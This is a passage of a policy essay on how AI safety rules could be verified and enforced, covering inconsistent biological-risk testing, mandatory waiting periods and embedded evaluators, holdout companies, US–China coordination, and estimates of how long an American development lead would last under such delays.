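Testing is harder to check than marking because there is no agreed measure of whether a model is safe. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that developers' tests for biological risks use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so they are hard to compare. Martino Lena adds that developers still partly decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing. Two companies could both report that their models had passed, even if one had tried much harder to make its model fail.

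A waiting period leaves even less evidence in the finished product. Anthropic lets its staff use a new model for safety and security work during the 14-day wait, so an inspector would have to know what each experiment was for. Research on making a model follow instructions might improve both its safety and its abilities. Amodei therefore considers embedded evaluators essential for verifying any slowdown. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies, according to Martino Lena.

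The damage from a holdout depends on the type of danger. If a terrorist needs only one unsafe model, four careful companies can't make up for a fifth that is careless. Partial coverage helps much more against accidents. In the earlier example, five unsafe models had a combined 4.9 per cent risk of disaster. If a law cut the risk from four of them to 0.1 per cent each and missed the fifth, the total would fall to about 1.4 per cent. This assumes the fifth company doesn't use the extra time to build something more dangerous.

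National laws alone can't solve this problem. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the participating states agreed that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. The US and China have set up a hotline for AI incidents. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Neither step limits how fast a company in either country can develop AI.

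An American law could still work for a while without China's agreement. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If each new model doubled the speed of research, each 90-day wait would use up 45 days of that lead, and the lead would last about four to eight models. If each model made research only 20 per cent faster, the lead would last about 12 to 24 models. Both estimates assume that Chinese developers don't wait and would otherwise keep pace. The US could use that time to negotiate, but its companies would have more reason to oppose the law as the lead shrank.
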